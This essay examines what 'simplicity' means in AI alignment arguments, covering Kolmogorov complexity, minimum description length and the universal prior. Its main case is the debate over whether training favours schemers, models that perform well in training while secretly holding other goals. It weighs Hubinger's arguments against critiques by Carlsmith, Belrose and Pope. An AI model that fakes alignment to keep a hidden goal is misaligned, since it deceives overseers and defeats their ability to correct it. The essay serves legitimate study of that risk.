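# What "simplicity" means in different AI alignment arguments

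## What is measured when something is called simple

Several arguments in AI alignment rest on a preference for simplicity. In deceptive alignment, or scheming, a model performs well in training because doing so serves a different goal that it holds. Some researchers expect training to produce schemers partly because a schemer's goal can be very simple. Researchers working on how to learn what people value hope that the simplest account of a person's behaviour will separate what the person wants from the mistakes the person makes. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have proposed the shortest description of a network as the standard for a good explanation of it. In the theory of deep learning, a bias toward simple functions is a leading candidate explanation for why networks do well on examples they never saw in training.

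All four arguments use the same word, but it may not refer to the same property in each. They apply it to a goal, an account of a person, an explanation and a function, which are different objects that people measure in different units. Experiments showing that networks favour simple functions would not establish that networks favour simple goals, unless somebody also showed that the two kinds of simplicity go together. In *Scheming AIs*, a long examination of whether advanced models will perform well in training in order to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) found the discussion of simplicity "often problematically vague", both about what simplicity is and about the sense in which training selects for it.

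### Many rules fit the same examples

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains the network by adjusting these parameters step by step. At each step, the training program runs the network on a small batch of examples, computes a score for how wrong the outputs are (the loss), calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and moves each one slightly in that direction. After enough steps, the network fits its examples, often perfectly. A large network could fit the same examples in an enormous number of ways, and the examples alone do not determine which of these training produces.

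Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example in which inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion rules agree with these observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer, so a learner that began by giving every rule equal weight would still consider all nineteen answers equally likely. Most people would guess the rule f₁(x) = x, and so answer 0. But the rule f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits just as well, since the added product is zero at all three observed inputs, and it sends 0 to 9.

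A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it pick one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward solutions that score as simple on some stated measure. The choice of measure matters even in this small example. By polynomial degree, f₁ is simpler than f₂. But degree is a poor measure for the rule that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten, which takes one short phrase to describe but which low-degree polynomials fit very badly. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that past success cannot settle the choice of measure, because inferring the right bias from earlier problems is itself a learning problem and needs its own bias.

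*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes two ways a bias can enter. A designer can restrict the set of rules the method may return, as when a statistician fits only straight lines, or the method can prefer some rules within a larger set. Modern networks can represent so many rules that the restriction explains little of their success. Most of the interest is therefore in the preference, meaning which of the perfectly fitting solutions SGD tends to reach.

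### Function, algorithm and parameters

A network can be described at three levels: its function (its input-output behaviour), its algorithm (the procedure that produces that behaviour) and its parameters (the numbers that store the procedure). For example, a network might add hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. One algorithm for this adds the two numbers and subtracts 12 if the result exceeds 12. Another looks up the answer in a table of 144 entries. Both compute the same function, but the first takes a line to write down and the second takes most of a page. Whether the network counts as simple may therefore depend on whether the question is about its function or its algorithm.

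Trained networks do differ in this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, which is addition on a clock with any chosen number of hours. With the training set fixed, small changes to the training settings and starting parameters led to qualitatively different algorithms. Some networks used the Clock algorithm, which places the inputs on a circle and adds their angles (as described in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, 2025). Others used a less intuitive procedure that Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza, and some ran several algorithms in parallel.

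Different parameter settings can implement the same algorithm, just as different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, swapping two internal units of a network, along with all their connections, changes the list of parameters without changing anything the network does. So the number of parameter settings can differ from the number of algorithms they implement, which can in turn differ from the number of functions those algorithms compute.

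### Program length and the choice of language

The standard formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin introduced independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x, or "program length" for short, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives this as K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }, where |p| is the length of program p in bits.

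Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates description length with two strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it almost certainly does little more than quote the whole string, because there are too few short programs to produce every string of that length. For any description method fixed beforehand, the chance that it shortens a random string by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

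Kolmogorov complexity (K) is a property of strings, so anyone applying it to a network or a goal must first decide how to write that object as a string. No program can compute K for every string, so experimenters have to measure something else instead, typically the output length of an ordinary compression program.

Program length also depends on what the computer already has. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of sending someone the text of *Hamlet*. The sender can provide the whole play, a compressed file if the recipient has the software to unpack it, or a one-line download command if the recipient has an internet connection. If the recipient knows the play by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. Similarly, a goal may need a long definition from scratch but only a short one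 for a model that already has the relevant concepts.

The dependence on a chosen computer looks at first like a fatal defect, since a string that is short to produce in one programming language might be long in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Suppose the shortest Python program for some string is 500 bits long. A computer that runs LISP can produce the same string from a program that opens with a Python interpreter written in LISP and continues with those 500 bits. The string's complexity in LISP therefore exceeds its complexity in Python by at most the length of the interpreter, whatever the string, and the same reasoning works in the other direction. For any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that

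|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

This result is strong for long strings. If c is 10,000 bits, a string whose complexity is a million bits in one language has a complexity within one per cent of that in the other.

Arguments in alignment, however, mostly compare two particular hypotheses, and there the constant c can decide which one counts as simpler. Suppose hypothesis A takes 300 bits in language U and hypothesis B takes 330. Switching to language V may lengthen A by up to c bits and shorten B by up to c bits, so the theorem guarantees that A stays simpler only if the gap between them exceeds 2c. If c is 10,000 bits, a gap of 30 bits is far too small. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that the order of the choices matters. For two languages fixed in advance, the disagreement per symbol shrinks to zero as strings get longer, but if the string is fixed first,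 one can then pick two languages that disagree about it by any amount. For example, adding a one-character command that prints B to any universal language produces another universal language, in which B is about as simple as anything can be. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a study of short sequences, treats this dependence on the choice of language as a fundamental problem.

Goertzel (2020), in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, notes a problem with requiring a natural language that avoids such tricks. If the natural language is the simplest one, choosing it requires a measure of simplicity for languages, which raises the same question again. If something other than simplicity determines the choice, that criterion deserves at least as much attention as Occam's razor, the traditional advice to prefer the simpler hypothesis. Carlsmith is milder, saying only that he cannot tell when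 the constant matters to the case about scheming. Whether any measure of simplicity is ultimately objective remains in dispute. On a cautious reading, the claim that one goal is simpler than another is incomplete until somebody names the language or shows that the gap is large in every reasonable language.

### From short programs to a prior

Program length becomes a theory of learning once it determines how much weight a hypothesis gets before any data arrive. Solomonoff's construction imagines a computer that reads its program from coin flips. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program p is 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit halves it. The universal prior of a string is the chance that the computer outputs that string:

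P(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that output x.

The shortest program contributes the largest term, so as a rule of thumb, a hypothesis of program length K gets a weight of about 2^(−K). On this scale, the 30-bit gap between A and B is a factor of about a billion. Changing the language can thus turn overwhelming odds for A into overwhelming odds for B, even though the change is only a detail under the invariance theorem.

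To keep the sum finite, a valid program must mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. Bédard shows that the definition breaks down without this rule. For a machine that ignores its input and always prints x, every string of bits would count as a program for x, and the sum would be infinite. With the rule, the total over all programs is at most 1, by a result known as Kraft's inequality.

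The clearest benefit a learner gets from this prior is a provable guarantee about prediction. Suppose a learner combines the forecasts of many predictors, giving predictor i an initial weight w(i) and shifting weight toward whichever ones forecast well. If error is measured by the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened, then on every sequence, however long, the combination's total error exceeds predictor i's by at most −log₂ w(i) bits. If the weights follow program length, a predictor with a 300-bit program can beat the combination by at most 300 bits in total. But the proof works for any positive weights. Sterkenburg concludes that the universal prior is reliable because it leaves no computable predictor out, and he doubts that the preference for short programs adds anything to the explanation. No actual computer can run the full mixture over all programs, and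 a finite approximation loses the guarantee of reliability on every computable pattern.

### Paying for the model: minimum description length

Statisticians needed a version that they could run. Minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 on, replaces arbitrary programs with more limited codes whose lengths a computer can work out. The rule is to choose the hypothesis H that minimises

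L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number needed to state the data D with the help of the hypothesis. For the second term there is a standard choice, −log₂ P(D|H), so that data cost few bits when the hypothesis made them probable.

Suppose that 1,000 coin flips come up heads 900 times. Recording each flip as one bit takes 1,000 bits. Encoding the flips using the hypothesis that the coin lands heads with probability 0.9 takes log₂(1/0.9), about 0.152 bits, for each head and log₂(1/0.1), about 3.32 bits, for each tail. The total is 900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.32, or about 469 bits.

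The message must also include the figure 0.9, because the recipient needs it to decode the rest. A thousand flips determine a coin's bias only to about one part in √1000, so about 32 values are worth telling apart, and specifying one of them takes 5 bits. In general, a parameter takes about ½ log₂ n bits for n data points, plus a small constant. The total is about 474 bits, less than half the length of the raw record. A cruder code that reserves a codeword for every possible number of heads from 0 to 1,000 uses 10 bits for the parameter, for a total of 479.

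*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses a different two-part description. The first part is the number of heads, and the second is the position of the actual sequence in a list of all sequences with that many heads. For this coin, the two parts take about 10 and 464 bits, again 474 in total.

The first term keeps MDL from treating noise as structure when the pattern is weak. If the coin had landed heads 510 times, stating a bias of 0.51 would shorten the encoding of the flips by about 0.3 bits but take 5 bits, so MDL would select the fair coin. Stating a bias begins to shorten the total description at around 542 heads.

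The term L(H) also depends on the choice of language because, as Grünwald warns, a hypothesis can be very long under one code and very short under another. The code must at least be fixed before anyone sees the data, or one could assign the codeword "1" to whatever sequence occurred and claim to have compressed it to a single bit. Later versions of MDL reduce the arbitrariness by assigning a code to a whole family of hypotheses. Prequential codes, which count the bits needed to encode each new example using a learner's predictions, avoid stating a hypothesis at all.

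Grünwald also stresses that MDL is a strategy for learning from limited data and does not assume that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. If the true curve is an exponential and the method may use only polynomials, it will choose a low-degree polynomial at first and higher degrees as data accumulate. The low-degree polynomial is false, but choosing it makes the best use of a small sample.

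### Three senses of simplicity for a trained model

None of these definitions yet fixes what it means for a trained network to be simple. Carlsmith distinguishes three things that people have meant.

Rewriting simplicity is the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's learned algorithm in code, such as Python. Carlsmith finds this notion in the work of the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, whose simplicity argument for scheming he examines. The measure is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity and likewise depends on the choice of programming language. It also assumes that the network implements an algorithm that can be described more abstractly than by its parameters. If the only faithful rewriting is a list of every parameter, the measure is of little use.

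Parameter simplicity is the amount of the network's own capacity that an algorithm takes up, roughly the number of parameters that encode it. Carlsmith mostly prefers this notion because it avoids the imaginary rewriting and refers to a resource that SGD actually has to allocate. He leaves open how to measure it. A plain count can mislead because formulas with the same number of parameters can differ in flexibility. Grünwald reports a comparison of two formulas from psychophysics, Fechner's and Stevens', for how bright a light seems at a given intensity. Each has two adjustable parameters. Researchers generated small samples from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to them. Stevens' formula, which is more flexible, fitted better in 67 per cent of the trials, even though Fechner's had produced the data.

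Trivial simplicity is just high prior probability. Carlsmith's example is a murder in a town of a thousand people, all equally likely to be guilty. "The murderer is a man" counts as simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because half the town fits the first description and far fewer people fit the second. Establishing the first hypothesis takes one bit of evidence, while establishing the second takes between seven and eight bits if five people fit it. How complicated each suspect is doesn't matter, so a hypothesis can be trivially simple because it covers many cases, even if each case would take a long description to pick out.

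Occam's razor is the claim that simpler hypotheses are more probable. The claim has content, and could be false, if the measure of simplicity is chosen without looking at the probabilities. If trivial simplicity is used instead, the claim becomes that more probable hypotheses are more probable. No observation could count against that, and it implies nothing about neural networks.

It is easy to slide from one version to the other because codes and probabilities are interchangeable. For every probability distribution P, there is a code that gives each outcome x a length of −log₂ P(x) bits, rounded up. Someone who put half of all prior probability on the rule f₂ could therefore correctly report that f₂ has a one-bit description. Ebtekar and colleagues infer that simplicity looks like "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have". Sterkenburg reaches the same conclusion about machine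 learning. Every predictor corresponds to some code and therefore has some simplicity bias, so advice to build a simplicity bias into a learning method is empty unless it specifies a particular code.

### Four questions for any appeal to simplicity

An argument from simplicity has a definite meaning only once its author has specified what object is simple, in what language it is simple, what pressure selects for it, and what is supposed to follow.

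The object called simple may be a function, an algorithm or a set of parameters. It may also be one component of an algorithm, such as a model's goal, which can be short even if the algorithm is long. A class of rules can also be called simple, and much of classical learning theory concerns classes rather than individual rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the central result: if a learner picks a rule from a class of limited flexibility, its error on the training examples is probably close to its error on new ones. The theorem does not measure the simplicity of an individual rule. In the wrap-around arithmetic above, f₁ belongs to a class of 361 straight-line rules, and f₂ belongs to a class of the same size, made up of the cubic rules that share its two leading terms.

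The description language may be a universal programming language, a code for coin biases, the network's own parameters, or the format of a compression program. As the *Hamlet* case shows, an account of the language should include anything the description uses that isn't counted in its length.

The four arguments differ most in what selects for simplicity. In some, SGD and the random draw of starting parameters do the selecting. In others, a person chooses the shortest available account, and no process pushes the world toward matching it. Even when SGD does the selecting, the proposed mechanism has to favor the kind of simplicity the argument measures. The mechanism Carlsmith finds most convincing is that an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves the rest free for other work that improves performance. This is a reason to expect parameter simplicity, but it supports rewriting simplicity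 only to the extent that the two correlate.

The conclusion may be a forecast of what training will produce, a claim about what somebody wants, a verdict on an explanation, or a promise of accuracy on new data. Each needs its own support. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent explanations of deep learning lack the support they need. These explanations call individual networks simple because they have small parameter values or short descriptions, but no theorem connects those properties to accuracy on new data in the way that the classical theorem does for classes. They argue that these explanations rely on the familiar word "simplicity" in place of a theorem.

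The table gives the answers that proponents of each argument usually have in mind. The planner-reward pair in the second row splits an agent's behaviour into what the agent wants (a reward function) and how it turns those wants into actions (a planner).

| Use | What object is simple | In what language | What pressure selects for it | What is supposed to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment | The goal inside a trained model | Length as rewritten code, or parameters used | SGD | Training is likely to produce a schemer |
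| Inferring values | A planner-reward pair that accounts for behaviour | Program length | An observer's choice of the shortest account | The reward function in the pair is what the agent wants |
| Explaining a network | A description of the network's internal workings | Bits to state the description plus what it leaves over | A researcher's choice among explanations | The shortest explanation is the best one |
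| Generalisation | The function that the network computes | Length after compression, as a stand-in for program length | Random starting parameters and SGD | The network predicts new examples well |

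## Program length, counting and the case for deceptive alignment

In the argument about deceptive alignment, "simple" describes the goal inside a trained model. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), the edited transcript of a talk to alignment researchers, sets out the version of the argument that Carlsmith and others later examined. Hubinger's best guess is that training will produce schemers by default, and the simplicity of their goals is one of his two main reasons.

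### Models that the training score cannot separate

During training, a schemer behaves just like a model that sincerely has the intended goal. Both get the same score, so which one training produces depends on the inductive bias of SGD. Hubinger illustrates this with an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a network is trained to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit the training data perfectly, but when the network is shown the same shapes with the colours swapped, it always sorts by colour.

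The comparison rests on two assumptions. Hubinger first assumes that training is so varied that a model can score perfectly only if it fully understands what its designers want. He mentions an agent that researchers trained to fetch a gold coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Moving the coin exposes that mistake, and Hubinger imagines designers continuing until they have exposed every mistake of this kind.

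He also supposes, for this part of the talk, that training has low path dependence, meaning that different training runs end at much the same solution, so only the properties of the finished model matter. He has a separate argument for high path dependence, which concerns how much each step along the way improves the score and doesn't rely on simplicity. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought both were plausible.

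Hubinger describes the candidates with an analogy from another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, about a God who wants people to follow the Bible. An *internally aligned* model has the intended goal written into it, like Jesus Christ, who follows the Bible because he has God's own values. A *corrigibly aligned* model has the goal of finding out what its designers want and doing it, like Martin Luther, who wants to do what the Bible says and studies it to find out what that is. A schemer is like Blaise Pascal, who would rather be doing something else but follows the Bible carefully to stay out of hell.

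### Only the goal differs

Hubinger then treats a model as having three parts, so that its complexity is roughly

K(model) ≈ K(world model) + K(optimiser) + K(goal).

The world model is what the model knows about how the world works, the optimiser is its machinery for planning, and the goal is what that planning is meant to achieve. No candidate can score perfectly without understanding the world and planning well, so Hubinger takes the first two terms to be the same for all of them and compares only the goals. He also uses the simplest goal of each kind to represent the whole kind, which is a fair approximation under the universal prior because the shortest program usually has much of the probability.

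An internally aligned model has to contain a description of the entire intended goal, which could be very long if the goal is something like human values. A corrigibly aligned model needs only a description of what to defer to, but an accurate description also takes some length. Hubinger compares this model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees after hatching. That rule is short and usually picks out the duckling's mother, but it sometimes picks out a person, and a rule that gets those cases right has to be longer.

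A schemer can have almost any goal, such as making paperclips, stamps or gold coins, provided the goal reaches far enough into the future to make getting through training worthwhile. Its goal doesn't get longer when the designers ask for something more complicated, but the other two models' goals do. Hubinger concludes that the schemer is the simplest model when the intended goal is sufficiently complicated.

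The conclusion depends on the intended goal being complicated. Hubinger thinks that models trained only to predict text are less likely to become schemers, because prediction is such a simple objective. Carlsmith quotes a later paper by Hubinger and others, which describes the complexity of minimising prediction error as "competitive with the simplest possible long-term goals". He is puzzled that they think this goal is much simpler than seeking reward in the current episode (the current round of training). He also points out that the designers may be training for something as simple as collecting gold coins, in which case the complexity of human values is irrelevant.

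The assumption that the other two terms are equal is also open to doubt. A schemer has to reason about why a good score serves its goal and when to stop behaving well. Hubinger counts this reasoning as extra running time, not extra program length, so a pure length measure ignores it. Carlsmith replies that the reasoning might also take additional parameters, especially if the model's planning is messier than in the three-part picture.

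Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that networks will have a separate goal at all. Planning machinery that could serve any goal has to keep a lot of information that is useless for the current one, so they expect training to produce something more specialised. Even if a system has an explicit internal objective, it may not pursue that objective in any useful sense. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the number of plans grew without limit, they would expect the winner to be a plan that fools the classifier, such as having staff clean the room forever and never operate, rather than an ingenious plot to prevent lawsuits. Hubinger himself says that he doesn't necessarily expect models to have a goal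 separate from their planning machinery, and that he uses this structure because it is concrete enough to analyse.

### Pointing at a concept the model already has

The sum above includes the full description of each model's goal, as if it had to be specified from scratch. But Hubinger has already assumed that every candidate understands what the designers want, so its world model already contains that concept. The relevant quantity is then the conditional complexity K(goal | world model). Carlsmith thinks this matters more than any estimate of how complex the goals are in themselves. Schemers especially need to understand the intended goal well, since they have to behave as if they had it.

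A model that already has a concept can make it a goal with a *pointer*, which amounts to the instruction "go for that". Carlsmith asks why pointing at a complicated concept should take more parameters than pointing at a simple one. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may well be harder to learn, but it is much less clear that a model with both concepts needs noticeably more parameters to aim at wabi-sabi than at pleasure.

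One could answer that simpler concepts have shorter addresses. Suppose the model keeps its concepts in a numbered database, with pleasure at location 15 and wabi-sabi at location 125,355. The second number takes longer to write. This answer works only if the database is ordered by complexity, and Carlsmith sees no particular reason to assume that.

He thinks the better version of the argument ignores how complicated the concepts are and compares only their addresses. Suppose the intended goal is at address 12,634 and reward is at address 35,364. If at least one concept in the first hundred addresses could serve as a schemer's goal, the schemer's goal has the shortest address. In binary, the addresses take at most 7 bits for the schemer's goal, 14 for the intended goal and 16 for reward, leaving aside the few bits needed to mark where an address ends. The schemer's goal may be a complicated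 concept, but SGD can choose from many such goals, so at least one of them is likely to have a short address.

### How much a schemer's goal could save

Carlsmith gives a rough upper limit for each version. For the version in which the model represents a concept from scratch, he starts with models like GPT-4, which he takes to have on the order of a trillion parameters. He assumes that at most 1 per cent of these, or 10 billion, represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts. That gives an average of at most a million parameters per concept. If the simplest schemer's goal took a single parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model. Because the million is an average, this limit holds for honesty only if honesty does not need unusually many parameters for a concept of its kind.

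The limit is far lower for pointers. If the model has 2^50 (about a quadrillion) concepts that could become goals, it could give each one a unique 50-bit label, so an efficient addressing system needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. Carlsmith assumes that the model's system is reasonably efficient, that the simplest goal of a perfect-scoring non-schemer has an address of about average length, and that each bit takes one parameter. A schemer's goal then saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He warns that the details could get tricky. Overall, he thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but the difference may be very small.

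### What fifty bits are worth

Fifty bits are a negligible share of the model's capacity. How much they should raise the expectation of a schemer depends on a different quantity, the strength of training's preference for each bit saved. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to be imagining that SGD selects a model with probability proportionate to its simplicity, and declines to take this for granted. Neither of them converts the 50 bits into odds. With the universal prior's weights of about 2^(−K), the conversion is

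2^50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^15.

If everything else were equal, a schemer whose goal was 50 bits shorter than another model's would be about a quadrillion times as likely as that model. The table converts the other figures in the debate the same way, counting each parameter as one bit.

| Length saved | Share of a trillion-parameter model | Odds at a factor of two per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 bits (intended goal against a schemer's goal in the database example) | 1 in 140 billion | 128 to 1 |
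| 10 bits | 1 in 100 billion | about 1,000 to 1 |
| 50 bits (Carlsmith's limit for pointers) | 1 in 20 billion | about 10^15 to 1 |
| 10,000 bits | 1 in 100 million | about 10^3,010 to 1 |
| 999,999 bits (Carlsmith's limit for a whole concept) | 1 in a million | about 10^301,030 to 1 |

The figures of 10 and 10,000 bits come from Hubinger, who describes alignment researchers as "some number of bits underwater", meaning the amount of selection they would have to add to training before it favoured a good model. He thinks they could cope with 10 bits, perhaps by combining several models, but that 10,000 might mean rebuilding the training process. He says the true figure is unclear. Ten bits of selection is equivalent to picking the best of about a thousand training runs, assuming somebody could recognise the best one, while fifty bits would take about a quadrillion runs, which is infeasible.

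The last two columns of the table correspond to different accounts of why training would favour simple models. On the account Carlsmith finds most convincing, a simpler algorithm leaves parameters free for other useful work. Fifty spare parameters in a trillion would barely improve the score, so the preference for simplicity should be very weak.

The other account treats SGD as something like a random draw from all the parameter settings that fit the data. Each additional bit that a model needs set a particular way then halves the number of settings that qualify, regardless of the network's size or the share of its capacity that the model uses. Measurements of which functions random networks compute provide evidence about how realistic this account is.

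There are also rates in between. If the weight of a model were 2^(−βK), with β = 1 for the universal prior, a 50-bit saving would favor the simpler model by 32 to 1 at β = 0.1, but by only 1.4 to 1 at β = 0.01. Even if schemers have simpler goals, we can't say how much more probable that makes scheming until someone defends a value for β.

The steep rate at which probability falls with length strengthens the argument, but it also means that a small difference elsewhere in the model could reverse the conclusion. Suppose a schemer's goal is 50 bits shorter, but the extra reasoning it needs takes 60 bits to specify. The schemer is then 10 bits longer overall, and the odds are about a thousand to one against it. Hubinger assumes that the other terms are equal. That would have to be true to within a few dozen bits, out of the billions that a large world model presumably takes, and he gives no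 reason to think it is.

The choice of description language causes the same problem, since switching programming languages can change a length by far more than 50 bits. If each bit changes the odds enough for a 50-bit difference to be overwhelming, it is unclear which side the odds favour. Giving each bit so little weight that such errors don't matter would make the 50-bit difference unimportant too.

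### Goals that have nothing to do with training

If SGD selects very hard for simple goals, and the route it takes doesn't matter, the argument implies that schemers would have the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever they were trained to do. Carlsmith uses "maximize hydrogen" as a stand-in for that goal. A model trained only to collect gold coins would then end up trying to maximize hydrogen, even if hydrogen had never come up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of this result, and notes that the usual stories about schemers involve goals with some connection to training, such as wanting gold things for all time.

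A defender could say that concepts prominent in training come to have short descriptions in the model, which would explain why a schemer wants gold things and not hydrogen. But the intended goal and the reward are especially prominent in training, so their descriptions would become short too, and the schemer's advantage would shrink. The schemer could still be simpler if some other prominent concept had an even shorter description.

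Very strong selection for simple goals would also undermine the motive for scheming. A schemer behaves well in training so that its goal will survive. If SGD kept replacing goals with simpler ones no matter how the model behaved, a model whose goal was not already the simplest would lose it and gain nothing by behaving well. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's answer that the model might think it has some chance of being the one the inductive biases favour, and so should make sure it also scores well. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model that could tell its goal was not the simplest would think it had such a chance.

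Carlsmith's remaining doubt is about why SGD would have a simplicity bias at all. One common explanation is that real-world patterns tend to be simple, so a learner that favours simple patterns predicts better. This explanation doesn't carry over to goals, because unless some strong form of moral realism holds, there is no true goal for a simple guess to match. If SGD favours simple goals, that would have to be something like a carry-over from prediction, where simplicity helps. Carlsmith compares this to a person who thinks there are no moral facts but still prefers a simple morality because simple theories have done well elsewhere.

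### Counting schemers, and the overfitting parody

Hubinger introduces the simplicity argument by counting. There is essentially one way to be Christ, several ways to be Luther, who can point to the Bible in different ways, and a huge number of ways to be Pascal, the schemer in this analogy, who can care about anything. This count makes scheming simple only in the trivial sense, which Carlsmith separates from the claim about goal length. Schemers could be common among high-scoring models even if no individual schemer were simpler than an honest model.

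Carlsmith calls the plainest form the strict counting argument. Schemers can score well with a very wide range of long-term goals, while non-schemers need fairly specific ones. So there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers and, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

Belrose and Pope respond with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. The argument is that a network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, whereas a network that only memorises its training examples can do anything on new ones. More networks therefore overfit (fit the training examples but fail on others) than generalise, so SGD should be expected to select one that overfits.

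Belrose and Pope work this through for an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums is 19,999 to the power of 100 million. About 10^430,096,561 of these functions fit the 992 training examples perfectly. Belrose and Pope report that the proportion of those that also get more than half of the remaining sums right was too small for standard software to compute. A rough calculation with logarithms puts it at one in 10^185,000,000. Networks do learn to add from those examples, which would never happen if every function that fits were equally likely.

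Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why networks generalise. Belrose and Pope describe experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples. In a two-way classification task, SGD without the added term reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on the test set, although it passed close to many solutions that scored below 53 per cent.

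Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The chance is 1/3 if one picks two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord at right angles to it, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint inside the circle. The question has no answer unless one knows how the chord is drawn, and the essay argues that questions about "a random goal" have the same problem.

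A commenter on that essay objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The essay's author replied with a biological example. Of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a minute fraction would give it legs, yet evolution routinely produces legs. The share of the space that something occupies is weak evidence of whether a process that selects strongly for it will produce it. Counting goals therefore can't settle whether training would select for friendliness in this way.

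### What is left of the counting argument

The overfitting parody counts functions, and much of the later dispute was about whether anyone had meant to count them. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), a memo that drew on a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, argues that counting functions is the error, because SGD adjusts parameters and some functions correspond to vastly more parameter settings than others. A repaired argument would have to estimate what volume of parameter space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions.

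According to Turner, Hubinger agrees that counting functions is invalid but denies having done it. In the exchanges that followed, Hubinger said at different points that the argument should count parameter settings, algorithms, or infinite bit strings that a universal computer runs as programs. He also accepted that nobody understands parameter space well enough to do the count there, which leaves only the count of programs with definite mathematics behind it. If every bit string is equally likely, counting programs gives the universal prior again.

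The parody does not work against a count over programs, as the addition example shows. A program that stores the 992 training answers needs log₂ 19,999, or about 14.3, bits per answer. That is about 14,000 bits in total, even before it lists the questions. A program that adds might take 500. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the adding program outweighs the stored table by a factor of more than 2^13,000. The many ways of completing the table on new examples do not help it, because together they share a weight of only about 2^(−14,000). A count over programs therefore predicts that the learner will generalise.

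The same calculation also works as a reply to a second parody by Belrose and Pope, in which a preference for simplicity favours a network that memorises its training examples and gives a constant answer everywhere else. The constant answer adds little to the length of the program, but the program must also include a long table of the memorised examples.

This doesn't make the count a reliable guide to schemers, because a rule can give wrong answers without containing a table. "Add the two numbers, but answer 0 if the first is 7,777" takes perhaps a few dozen bits more than plain addition, and it fits the training set unless one of the 992 examples happens to begin with 7,777. Schemers, as Hubinger describes them, are similarly compact because they can work out what the designers want whenever they need to, instead of storing a list of good behaviour. The simplicity argument was meant to establish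 whether a schemer is a little longer or a little shorter than an honest model, and the success of networks at ordinary tasks doesn't settle that. Turner goes further and considers a count over programs irrelevant to neural networks, an objection that also applies to arguments that penalize programs for their running time.

In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, one commenter argues that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". The list of goals that begins with aardvark and abacus is much longer than the list that contains only helpfulness. Equivalently, "the goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", if random bits can fill in the rest. This is correct for a prior over strings of bits. But another commenter asks what counting contributes once some goals have more weight than others. Any given lottery ticket will probably lose, because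 most tickets lose and all have the same chance. Most guesses about the bias of a coin are also wrong, but after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, a guess close to 0.6 is safe.

Kraft's inequality makes this precise for goals. The weights of all the addresses in the model's database add up to at most 1. If the intended goal's address is k bits long, that goal has weight 2^(−k), and the goals of all possible schemers together have weight at most 1 − 2^(−k). The odds in favour of a schemer, based on goals alone, are therefore at most (2^k − 1) to 1, however many goals a schemer could have.

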